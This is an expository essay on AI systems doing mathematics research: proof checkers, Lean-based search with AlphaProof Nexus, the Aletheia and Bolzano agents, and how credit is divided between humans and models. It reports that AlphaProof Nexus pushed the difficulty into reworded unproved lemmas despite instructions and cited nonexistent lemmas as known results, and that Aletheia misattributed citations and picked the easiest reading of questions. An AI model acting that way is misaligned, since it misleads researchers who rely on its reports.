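*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to judge a candidate solution without checking its reasoning directly. The method shows a model the solution as an example and measures how well the model then solves related problems with known answers. The idea is that a correct solution contains a method that carries over to the related problems. For gpt-oss-120b, this score ranked a correct solution above a wrong one about 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when the model graded the solutions directly and 50 percent for guessing.

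A newer model in a more careful harness did much better. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, asked specialists for research projects with no known solution and solved 5 of the 18 they received. GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs and, in separate calls, accepted 17 of them. The specialists confirmed all 17. An earlier version also used one model to both write and check proofs, but it missed the same kinds of errors when checking as it made when writing, and accepted more wrong proofs. The later version checks in stages whether the problem statement is unchanged, whether the cited theorems exist and are quoted correctly, and whether each step follows.

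Although all 17 accepted proofs were correct, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16 percent. Correct candidates were also common in this test, making up at least 8 percent of the total. At that rate, about 89 percent of the proofs accepted by even the referee in the example above would be correct. The result is encouraging for problems within the model's reach, but it doesn't show that the checker would be as reliable on problems where only one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

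### Formal proof search

In formal proof search, the model writes its proof in Lean, and Lean's response guides the next try. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, did this on a large scale with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. The system's basic agent starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, where the proof should be. The model can edit only marked parts of the file, so it can add definitions, lemmas and proof steps but can't change the theorem.

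The model proposes an edit and Lean compiles the file. If compilation fails, the harness passes the error message to the model, which tries again. An episode has many such turns. If placeholders remain at the end of an episode, the model writes what it has learned into the file as a comment, and a new episode starts from that file. Once no placeholders remain, a separate program checks that the proof is of the original theorem and that the model hasn't added assumptions. Several copies of the agent can run side by side without sharing anything, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

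A run on Erdős problem 125 is an example of this loop. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, and let B be the same kind of set in base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The problem is to determine whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that for every large enough N, they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N.

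In this run the agent could also call AlphaProof, an older Google system trained to prove statements in Lean. The model thought for five minutes, decided that the answer was no, and split the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three. Nearly all the difficulty was in the fourth, so the model broke it up further. One part was to find powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, and another was to show that the sums have gaps near those powers. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest.

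The gaps come from powers of 3 and 4 that are close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so a sum of two numbers below these limits is at most 206. Any other sum includes a number that is at least 243, so none of the numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. The proof uses larger and larger pairs of close powers to show that such gaps thin out the set.

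The most elaborate version of the agent attempted all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in a public collection. It settled 9 of them, or 2.5 percent, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per statement. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The nine are parts or variants of seven numbered problems, and one variant is a generalisation that Erdős didn't pose. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9 percent, from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their known or suspected properties.

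In its most promising unfinished attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, and instructions not to do this had no effect. Other attempts relied on nonexistent lemmas that the agent described as known results. A careless referee might accept either kind of proof, but an exact checker like Lean can't, because a placeholder remains where the lemma's proof should be.

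Other groups also use formal proofs. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called AxiomProver solved and formalized Fel's conjecture, a research problem in algebra. For its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, the research group Epoch AI requires a Lean proof of each conjecture or its negation.

### Simple and complex agents

In addition to the basic loop, the full-featured agent can call AlphaProof and runs an evolutionary search, like AlphaEvolve's, over a shared store of unfinished proofs. Unfinished proofs have no natural score, since Lean only reports whether a proof compiles and whether it is complete. A cheaper model therefore ranks them seven at a time by how clear, plausible and original they are, and the harness converts the rankings into ratings like those used in chess. A bad rating wastes computing but can't get an invalid proof accepted,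 because acceptance depends only on Lean's check.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler versions of the agent on the nine solved Erdős problems. To their surprise, the basic agent solved all nine. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but about twice as expensive on most of the others. They had chosen the full-featured design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they were planning the project. They attribute the simple agent's better results to improved language models and to the value of Lean's feedback.

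The same comparison also tested the model's contribution directly. With the basic loop and the checker unchanged, a stronger model solved all nine problems and two smaller Gemini models solved none, at least within the budgets tested. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The choice of model mattered less in the AlphaEvolve experiment on convolutions, where a cheap model needed only about twice as many calls as an expensive one.

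Two things limit the comparison between agents. The nine problems were chosen because the full-featured agent had solved them, so the test could not include a problem that only the basic agent can solve. The solved problems cost a few hundred dollars each, but this figure excludes the 344 problems that were not solved. If each failure had also cost 300 dollars, the total would be about 12,000 dollars per solution. The researchers also ran the basic agent 100 times on each problem and grouped the runs to see how the chance of success grows with the budget. The gains shrank as the groups grew, as they must when every run has the same chance p of success.

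Later tests have kept to simple designs. *OEIS Open* (2026) measures how many OEIS conjectures models can settle. Its agent has a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget, and it usually has to stop after spending 50 dollars on a conjecture.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even an exact checker doesn't establish that a formal statement means the same as the original, and translation into Lean is error-prone. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their system to translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Nearly all of the translations compiled, but only 57 to 62 percent, depending on the model, had the right meaning. The system still did much better than general-purpose coding agents with the same models.

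Unfaithful statements are also likely to be over-represented among the solved ones, since a missing condition often makes a problem easy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 formal statements are unfaithful, and that an agent settles half of those but only 2 percent of the others. It will return 50 proofs of unfaithful statements and 18 proofs of faithful ones. Every proof is valid, but nearly three quarters of them don't answer the intended question. The checker formula applies here too, with the unfaithful statements as the false positives. This also resembles the search for loopholes in a scoring program, except that the gap is in the problem statement rather than in the code that checks the answer.

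Tsoukalas and colleagues took precautions against this. A Gemini model translated the OEIS conjectures, and before attempting each one, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gives the sequence's first few terms correctly. This check catches a wrong definition but not a mistranslated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence, so people also reviewed the solved conjectures by hand. The figure of 44 counts only those that passed this review and had no earlier proof. For the Erdős problems, experts compared the formal statement with the original after each success.

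These reviews changed some of the problems. The agent first settled versions of problem 125 and part of problem 741 in which "density" meant natural density, which requires the share of numbers up to N to approach a limit. This wasn't the intended meaning, so the researchers changed the word to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the agent solved both again. The agent also solved the real-valued version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, about whether two spaces of functions are the same. Green explained that the question was about complex-valued functions. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it works.

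Sometimes the original problem is itself flawed. Erdős problem 75 concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points and links. Aletheia, another Google DeepMind agent, solved the problem as listed on the website, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Specialists then noticed that Erdős's own wording was flawed, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have contained the mistake. In a stronger version of the question, for example, he had left out a condition on how many points the graph has.

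### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Only a small part of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits what a formal agent can build on. Aletheia therefore works in ordinary prose and relies on a language model to check its solutions. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia's three parts, all built on Gemini Deep Think. A generator writes a solution, a verifier judges it and a reviser repairs it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or it reaches a limit on attempts.

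The design separates the finished solution from the long working that produced it. Feng and colleagues observed that a model shown only the finished text recognises flaws it missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that pages of working may make a false conclusion look well supported. They do not determine which explanation is right.

One benefit is that Aletheia often gives no answer instead of a wrong one. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60 percent, and more than 82 percent of those solutions were correct. Without the loop, Deep Think improved with more computing until its performance leveled off, at a much lower level on the PhD-level exercises than on olympiad problems. Aletheia did better at every amount of computing tested. Web search reduced the number of invented references, but Aletheia could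 still misattribute results to real papers. In one case, it cited a 1976 paper for a "classical result" that isn't in it.

It was Aletheia that screened the 700 Erdős problems marked open, in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what became of the answers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 |
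| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5, later 4 |

These figures give a rough idea of the verifier's error rate. Leaving out the 12 ambiguous answers, Aletheia didn't return a technically correct solution on 625 problems, and on 137 of those, or 22 percent, it returned a wrong one. This rate is for the whole loop, in which the verifier may see several versions of a solution and can err on each. Nobody systematically checked the problems on which Aletheia returned nothing, so how often it discarded correct solutions is unknown.

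Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and many of those versions were trivial. Usually this happened because a technical term had two valid meanings. The website explains which one it uses, but Aletheia hadn't received those explanations. Feng and colleagues also observed that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that it wasn't the intended one.

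Finally, the researchers searched the literature for existing solutions, which took them longer than checking the proofs. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five by January 2026, then to four in February after an existing solution to part of problem 935 turned up. They consider even four an upper bound, and none of the solutions would make a research paper on its own. The most interesting one, to problem 1051, shows that certain infinite sums of fractions are irrational. Mathematicians working with Aletheia and Deep Think later extended it into a paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a Lean version of that paper in 8,513 lines, so one of the answers previously checked only by a model and human readers now has an exact check as well.

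Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems Aletheia had solved to Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and about twice as much computing, and it solved 8. For four of the five problems Deep Think missed, Aletheia had found the answer in an existing publication, so the difference may come largely from literature search rather than from the verifier and reviser. The comparison also favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had solved.

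### Bolzano's automated runs

Bolzano, an open-source system from Charles University in Prague, also relies on a model referee and works in rounds (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, *Bolzano*, 2026). In each round, one or more provers work on the problem, a verifier criticises their output, and a summarizer records the progress for the next round. The system keeps three documents between rounds, which only the verifier can change: general notes, detailed proofs and a report on the current state of the problem. The agents have no web access and can't run code, because the researchers wanted to test reasoning alone.

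The shared documents let later rounds build on earlier ones, but they also preserve errors. If the verifier accepts a false lemma, later agents may repeat it with growing confidence. The attempts and the verdicts on them are then far from independent.

After experts had checked Bolzano's solutions to eight selected problems, the researchers ran it without mathematical guidance on about 3,800 questions. A separate group of agents had extracted the questions from research papers, looked for existing answers and added the necessary definitions. Bolzano used one prover and either two or four rounds for each question.

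| Source of the problems | Attempted | Flagged as promising | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 (estimate) |
| Papers at STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference | 420 | 41 | 4 (confirmed) |
| Earlier papers at STOC and two similar conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 (estimate) |
| Papers linked to a combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 (estimate) |
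| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 |

The total of 214 includes 210 solutions from outside the STOC 2026 set, and that part, unlike the rest, is an estimate. It is based partly on language models' judgments of whether each proof is substantially correct and answers the question in the source paper. For many of the source papers, the researchers got feedback from the authors, which suggested that the estimate is reasonable. If the judging models miss the same errors as the models that wrote and flagged the proofs, the estimate will be too high. Some problems may also appear in more than one collection.

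The four STOC 2026 results are more reliable, because the researchers checked them carefully and the source papers' authors confirmed them. For two of the four, those authors reviewed only the main idea, not the full proof. One result compares two ways of representing a computation as a table. For a certain function, one needs only $2m$ rows and the other needs exactly $m2^m$, which for $m = 10$ means 20 rows against 10,240. Another is a polynomial with rational coefficients that is zero at a single point and positive everywhere else, even though that point's coordinates are not rational.

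Comparing 4 out of 420 with 90 out of 1,600 doesn't show that the STOC problems were harder. The researchers selected four of the 41 flagged answers to send to authors, so four is the number they confirmed, not an estimate of how many were correct. They also didn't systematically review the roughly 3,300 unflagged answers, some of which may be right. Because they didn't run the same models on the same questions without Bolzano, the experiment doesn't show how much the rounds of criticism and the shared notes contributed.

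## What an expert supplies when steering a model

People checked Aletheia's answers and Bolzano's automated solutions after the models had finished. A mathematician who steers a model can help earlier, by choosing a problem the model might be able to solve, restating it, breaking it into lemmas, proposing an easier setting, naming a technique, rejecting a wrong step, choosing among outputs or deciding when to stop. A finished proof rarely shows which of these the mathematician did, so the evidence comes from the participants' own accounts and the few transcripts they have published.

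### Three evenings on Nesterov's method

Gradient descent searches for the lowest value of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov added momentum, so that each step also depends on the one before. For a convex function, whose graph is shaped like a bowl, the gap to the lowest value after k steps is then at most of order 1/k², compared with 1/k for the plain method. But the bowl can have a flat bottom with many lowest points, so the points might drift along it forever even as the values approach the minimum. Nobody knew whether Nesterov's method always settles on a single point until *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) proved, with the help of GPT-5 Pro, that it does.

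Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried the problem before and failed. The most detailed accounts of the sessions come from OpenAI, which made the model and which Ryu later joined. According to OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), he picked a version of the problem that others had been unable to solve but that looked simple enough to have a short proof.

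He also started from an easier setting. If the steps become very small, Nesterov's method turns into a smooth motion, like that of a ball rolling in the bowl with friction that weakens over time. The position X(t) obeys

$$\ddot X+\frac{3}{t}\dot X+\nabla f(X)=0,$$

where dots stand for derivatives with respect to time and ∇f is the slope of the function f. Researchers in this field often prove something about the smooth motion first and then carry the argument over to the separate steps.

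Ryu worked from 8 p.m. to midnight on three consecutive evenings. The model began with a proof that contained a calculation mistake. He corrected it, saved the valid steps in a growing prompt, and moved the model to another approach whenever one seemed exhausted. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) mentions nearly a dozen approaches. Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80 percent of the model's arguments were wrong. Some of the wrong ones still contained a new idea, which they extracted and asked the model to develop.

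On the third evening, the model proposed a way to restructure the equations. The proposal was wrong as written, but Ryu recognised a useful feature in it. He worked that feature out more rigorously himself, then tested it by asking the model specific questions. He checked results by pasting them into new chats, where the model was better at finding mistakes than in the conversation that had produced them. He then went through the details by hand, and a student also verified the proof.

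The proof is short. For any lowest point z, let

$$E_z(t)=t^2\bigl(f(X)-f_*\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl\|t\dot X+2(X-z)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $f_*$ is the lowest value of f. Earlier researchers had shown that this "energy" never increases, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose that the ball keeps coming back close to two lowest points, a and b. Subtracting $E_b$ from $E_a$ cancels the terms with f and with the square of the speed, and leaves

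$$t\,h'+2h=E_a-E_b,\qquad h=\|X-a\|^2-\|X-b\|^2.$$

The right-hand side approaches a limit. Multiplying by t turns the left-hand side into the derivative of $t^2h$, so h approaches a limit too. But h is close to $-\|a-b\|^2$ whenever the ball is near a, and close to $+\|a-b\|^2$ whenever it is near b. These two values can both equal the limit only if a and b are the same point.

Jang and Ryu consider the subtraction the crucial step. They don't think it was obvious, since Ryu and several other researchers had missed it. Going back from smooth motion to separate steps was easier. They gave the model the finished proof, the theorem they wanted and an instruction to reuse the ideas, and they believe they could have done this part themselves in a day or two. Another group did it independently, starting from Ryu's public post about the smooth case, and had a manuscript three days later. GPT-5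 and later models fail when they are given the original problem without working through the smooth case first.

The accounts differ on who assembled the proof. Jang and Ryu say ChatGPT produced the final argument. OpenAI's article gives the model less credit, saying it could not combine the key suggestions into a complete proof on its own. Ryu told OpenAI that the work might have taken him weeks alone, but that he would have given up after three days. The model's steady supply of ideas kept him going, so it also influenced his decision about when to stop.

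The expert's check failed once. An early version of the paper also claimed partial results for weaker friction, based on an argument from the model. The argument looked like a natural extension of the main proof, and Jang and Ryu checked it less carefully because it wasn't part of their main result. They later found an error that invalidated all of the partial results.

### One prompt, written afterwards

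After the result became public, the computer scientist James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt for the smooth problem. It told the model not to search the web and restated the goal as proving that the path has only one cluster point, a point the path keeps coming back to. The last sentence suggested considering pairs of possible cluster points and following what happens to them. Jang and Ryu regard only that sentence as a hint, and a mild one. They report that GPT-5 Pro gave a correct proof on the third try.

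Besides the help in its last sentence, the prompt presents the statement as true, which nobody knew during the original sessions, and uses the easier setting from the start. Lee had presumably also seen the solution, so he would have known which of many possible suggestions would work.

The transcript that Jang and Ryu published also has a gap. The model subtracts the integral of $s\,(f(X(s))-f_*)$ over time from a modified energy, and it states without proof that the result can't fall indefinitely, which its last step requires. That is true only if the integral is finite. Earlier researchers had been unable to prove that it is finite for friction 3/t, and Jang and Ryu suspect that it can be infinite. However, the transcript does contain the subtraction of two energies, and using the usual energy with Jang and Ryu's own last step would complete the proof. The transcript is therefore good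 evidence that the model could find the decisive idea from a short hint, but weaker evidence that it could finish the proof alone.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test under the same conditions, because the company no longer offers GPT-5 Pro and later models may have been trained on the published proof.

### Claude's cycles

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a session in which the person steering the model supplied hardly any mathematics. The problem came from a book that Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, was writing. It concerns the points whose three coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. A move raises one coordinate by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The task is to divide all the moves into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved the case m = 3, which has 27 points and 81 moves. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions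 by computer for m from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule.

Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's wording and told it to record each exploration in a file before starting the next. Claude recast the problem as choosing, at each point, which trip takes which move. It first tried simple formulas, which failed, and then a brute-force search, which was too slow. It then tried a two-dimensional version and solved it.

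In exploration 15, Claude grouped the points into layers by the sum of their coordinates, so that every move leads from one layer to the next. Randomised searches found solutions for particular values of m but no pattern, and after exploration 25 Claude wrote that it needed "pure math". Exploration 27 produced a near-solution with only a few conflicting moves, and in exploration 29 Claude proved that a whole family of similar constructions could not work. Claude then went back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on a single coordinate. In exploration 31, about an hour after the start, it turned this observation into a short program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

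Stappers tested the program for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for all odd m. Knuth also showed that exactly 760 rules of the same kind work for all odd m, so Claude had found one of many solutions. During the session, Stappers restarted Claude after random errors and repeatedly reminded it to update its notes. The restarts and reminders kept the work going but gave Claude no guidance on where to look.

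Stappers ended the attempt at even m because Claude could no longer write working programs. In a later session of about four hours, he suggested CP-SAT, a Google program for solving combinatorial problems. This let Claude find individual solutions within seconds, but it still had no general rule. Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, soon got a construction for even m ≥ 8 from one OpenAI model and a 14-page proof from another.

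### The same help from people and from models

People usually still choose the problem. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that this is a judgement call people will go on making for a while. An expert can also choose a problem to make a test informative. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI describes giving GPT-5 the original version of a paper on gradient descent, whose revised version contained a better result. GPT-5 got about halfway from the old result to the new one. Bubeck adds that this was the only paper he had tried, which matters because the best of a hundred such attempts would be much weaker evidence.

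People can also isolate the statement on which a proof depends. Five computer scientists could bound the running time of certain algorithms if a claim in number theory was true. They turned to number theorists, and Carlo Pagano found a proof that was good enough for their purpose. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia then found another proof, with a better bound than any of the human attempts. But Aletheia started from a lemma that others had already separated from the rest of the problem.

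Zámečník and colleagues describe similar help with Bolzano's first eight problems. In a cryptography problem, researchers needed a security proof for a procedure that checks the values of many polynomials at many points together. They simplified the procedure and gave Bolzano a streamlined proof for the single-point case. Bolzano found the general proof in six rounds.

Another of the eight problems was about collisions, which are pairs of inputs that a function sends to the same output. The question was whether searching for collisions repeatedly, with later searches depending on earlier results, can solve more problems than a single search. Bolzano devised a suitable test problem and, after four rounds, returned a flawed proof. An expert kept the test problem but told Bolzano to "discard the case analysis strategy" and show instead that some collisions would reveal nothing useful. After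 four more rounds, Bolzano produced a nearly complete proof.

A hint can be much shorter. In *ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solves open math problem*, Conitzer recounts that his colleague Ryan O'Donnell suggested that the model try to prove one of Conitzer's open problems NP-hard. Roughly, a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that most experts consider intractable. O'Donnell is a theoretical computer scientist but doesn't work in that problem's area, so the hint required general experience rather than knowledge of the problem.

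In Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo's work on an inequality about networks, the roles were reversed, with a model supplying the main ideas and the mathematicians working out the details. They gave the same request to several models and found only Aletheia's answer, an outline, useful. In places they kept only the model's statements and found their own proofs.

For each kind of help in the table, there is also a case in which a model supplied it:

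| Contribution | From a person | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem within reach | Ryu picked one that might have a short proof | Agents extracted about 3,800 questions from papers for Bolzano |
| Restating it | James Lee asked for a proof that there is only one cluster point | Claude recast Knuth's problem as a choice at each point |
| Breaking it into lemmas | Computer scientists isolated a claim in number theory | AlphaProof Nexus split Erdős problem 125 into four lemmas |
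| Proposing an easier setting | Ryu began with smooth motion | Claude tried two dimensions before three |
| Naming a technique | Stappers suggested CP-SAT | Aletheia used a field unfamiliar to the people who had posed the question |
| Rejecting a wrong step | Ryu discarded most of the model's arguments | Claude proved that a family of constructions can't work |
| Choosing among outputs | Joonkyung Lee and Seo used only Aletheia's outline | Claude went back to the solution from exploration 20 |
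| Deciding when to stop | Stappers ended the attempt at even m | Aletheia gave up on many Erdős problems |

Zámečník and colleagues conclude that human guidance still mattered in early 2026 for choosing problems, setting overall strategy and verifying results. They see the same pattern in the GPT-5 experiments and in case studies by Woodruff, Mirrokni and colleagues using Google's Gemini. They also acknowledge that it is hard to separate human from machine contributions cleanly.

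### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Questioners unknowingly tensed up while Hans tapped and relaxed slightly at the right number, and he had learned to watch for these cues rather than calculate.

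Someone who knows the right answer can keep telling a model to try again until it gives that answer. The model may only be guessing, while the person, perhaps without meaning to, supplies the knowledge that singles out the correct guess. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that the person then deserves the credit.

Ryu's sessions differ from this because he didn't know the answer. But he could recognise many wrong steps, which can be enough to guide a model that is guessing. Suppose a proof needs five steps in a row, and each step a model proposes has a 1 in 5 chance of being right. If nobody checks the steps until all five are written, a correct proof takes $5^5$ = 3,125 attempts on average, or 15,625 steps. If an expert rejects each wrong step immediately, the average is five tries per step, or 25 steps in total. The model's chance of getting each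 step right is the same in both cases, and the expert never suggests an idea.

James Lee's prompt is closer to the original story because the solution was already public when he wrote it. Unlike in a live session, he wrote the whole prompt in advance and couldn't react to the model's output, so he couldn't have given it unconscious signals as it worked. The prompt itself could still have contained the answer.

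### What a short hint is worth

If a hint is measured in bits, as Gowers proposed, pointing to one of N candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 10 bits for N = 1,000. If only one of the 1,000 candidates leads to a proof and each takes a day to explore, trying them in random order takes about 500 days on average. The hint reduces this to one day. The length of an expert's messages is therefore a poor guide to how much the expert contributed.

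The figure is a maximum because the model may already favour the right candidate. If the model would choose an approach with probability q, telling it to use that approach conveys $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. This is again about 10 bits if the model chooses the approach once in a thousand attempts. If it chooses the approach half the time, the instruction conveys one bit, and a second attempt would probably have worked as well. The value of Lee's suggestion about pairs of cluster points therefore depends on how often GPT-5 Pro would have considered such pairs without it, which Jang and Ryu do not report.

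A hint is useless to a system that can't carry it out. When Hans had to give a number from 1 to 16, the signal to stop carried at most four bits, but those four bits were the whole answer. By contrast, Lee's suggestion contains neither an energy nor the idea of subtracting one energy from another. The model had to supply both, along with nearly all of the text. For a more direct comparison, Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think the request that had led Aletheia to its outline for Joonkyung Lee and Seo, with the same underlying model and a similar total amount of computing. Deep Think failed, so the request alone did not contain the answer.

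Both arguments can be right about the same proof, because a short hint can remove most of the search and still leave the model most of the proof to write. A result that depended on such a hint is good evidence that the model can carry out a plan, but not that it would have found the plan on its own.

### Recording who did what

Feng and colleagues propose rating each result on two scales. The scale for autonomy has three levels:

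| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core mathematics; the AI's part was minor, such as routine proofs they could have written themselves |
| C, collaboration | Both made essential contributions |
| A, essentially autonomous | The AI produced all the core mathematics, without essential human intervention |

The significance levels are 0 (negligible novelty), 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable research), 3 (a major advance) and 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Feng and colleagues rate Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 as A1 and Joonkyung Lee and Seo's paper as C2. They rate none of their own results above level 2, which is deliberately broad enough to cover most papers by professional mathematicians. If a conversation with a model only inspires somebody's idea, the result counts as H, even if the research wouldn't have happened otherwise.

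By these definitions, Jang and Ryu's result is C2. The theorem is publishable, the model supplied ideas that Ryu had missed, and Ryu supplied the easier setting and discarded the wrong arguments. But parts of the paper would get different ratings. The return from smooth motion to separate steps is closer to H, since Jang and Ryu could have done it in a day or two. A complete proof from James Lee's prompt would be closer to A, unless one considers the hint essential. The same theorem can therefore have more than one rating, because a rating describes how somebody obtained a proof. Knuth's result for odd m also fits C best, because Claude found the construction with almost no mathematical help and Knuth proved that it works.

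Zámečník and colleagues rate five of Bolzano's eight results as autonomous and six as publishable, but the autonomy ratings depend heavily on what counts as "essential" help. One of the autonomous results, in game theory, came after a researcher had pointed out the direction of the proof. They may be right that this help was minor, but a short hint about direction can save most of a search. Without a run that omits the hint, that result's autonomy rating is a matter of opinion.

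Feng and colleagues also record the main exchanges on a human–AI interaction card, which lists in order what people asked and what the model returned, and links to the full prompts and outputs. The card for a paper on constants in arithmetic geometry lists three requests, one for each of three types of group, and a correct answer to each. A card for the work that grew out of problem 1051 records that Aletheia solved the problem, a person generalised it and asked for something more interesting, and Deep Think proposed a further generalisation without a rigorous argument. People then weakened the assumptions of this generalisation and proved it.

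Such cards make the division of labour easy to see, but they can leave out failures. The card for Joonkyung Lee and Seo's paper doesn't mention the other models whose answers they found useless, so it omits one of their contributions, choosing among the outputs. Ryu's dozen approaches would hardly fit on a card. Feng and colleagues accept that some collaborations need another format, and suggest that authors at least publish the prompts and outputs containing the essential new ideas. That would still omit the unsuccessful attempts, which readers need to estimate how much selection took place.

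Accurate records matter partly because everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate. Feng and colleagues note that AI companies benefit from overstating what their models did, and that mathematicians can gain attention by overstating the AI's role in their own work. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes a June 2026 declaration by mathematicians and others that set out guidelines for the field. The summary in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists disclosing the use of tools first among the recommendations to researchers.

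The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has made more detailed demands of companies. Its nine members, who include Gowers and Vakil, take no payment for the work. They came together after OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and decided to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to publish the following for every result:

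- the name of the model
- the prompts
- a summary of the model's reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing
- how the company came to use AI on that problem

A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many problems of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. AGMAI would prefer that companies not test unreleased models on advanced mathematics at all.

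OpenAI drew on this advice a week later, when it released hundreds of results. It published estimates of the computing used, statistics on the number of problems attempted and 10 summaries of the model's reasoning. It didn't mention the prompts in its announcement. Most of the results came from a single prompt, so any mathematical help from people would be in that prompt.

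## Results from unguided runs

In an unguided run, a person can give the model mathematical help only in the prompt. In 2026 these prompts ranged from a request to attempt the Riemann hypothesis to two pages of instructions for 64 agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed very different amounts about failed attempts.

### The unit distance disproof

OpenAI found its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture while testing an unreleased model on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics or placed in a harness that searches through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

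The construction builds on Erdős's. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/√325, a point far from the edge has 24, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²) and each way gives eight directions. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give more directions but need larger grids, so the number of pairs at distance 1 grows only slightly faster than n.

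Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the model's point sets as the flattened "shadow" of a grid in a higher dimension. A simpler shadow shows how this can produce many pairs of points at distance 1. If you choose ten arrows of length 1 in different directions and mark every place you can reach from a starting point by adding some of them, using each at most once, you generally get $2^{10}$ = 1,024 points. These are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube pressed flat. Adding or removing one arrow moves you by exactly 1, so every point has ten neighbours at that distance, which makes 5,120 pairs. A plain 32 × 32 grid has the same number of points but only 1,984 such pairs.

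With d arrows there are $n = 2^d$ points with d neighbours each, so the number of neighbours grows like log n. This is too slow, because disproving the conjecture requires growth like a fixed power of n. The model got this faster growth from algebraic number theory. The points of Erdős's grid are Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length exactly 1.

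Larger number systems, called number fields, correspond to grids in higher dimensions. In a suitable field, the same ordinary prime splits into many more pairs of factors. With f pairs, there are $2^f$ ways to take one factor from each, and these choices can produce a huge number of steps of length 1. Two effects could cancel this gain: not every choice corresponds to an actual number in the field, and the grid can become sparser as the field grows. A 1964 theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees an infinite sequence of fields in which both effects stay small enough.

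In dimension f, the resulting set has at most $A^f$ points with an average of at least $B^f$ neighbours, where A and B are fixed numbers above 1. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least

$$n^{\log B/\log A},$$

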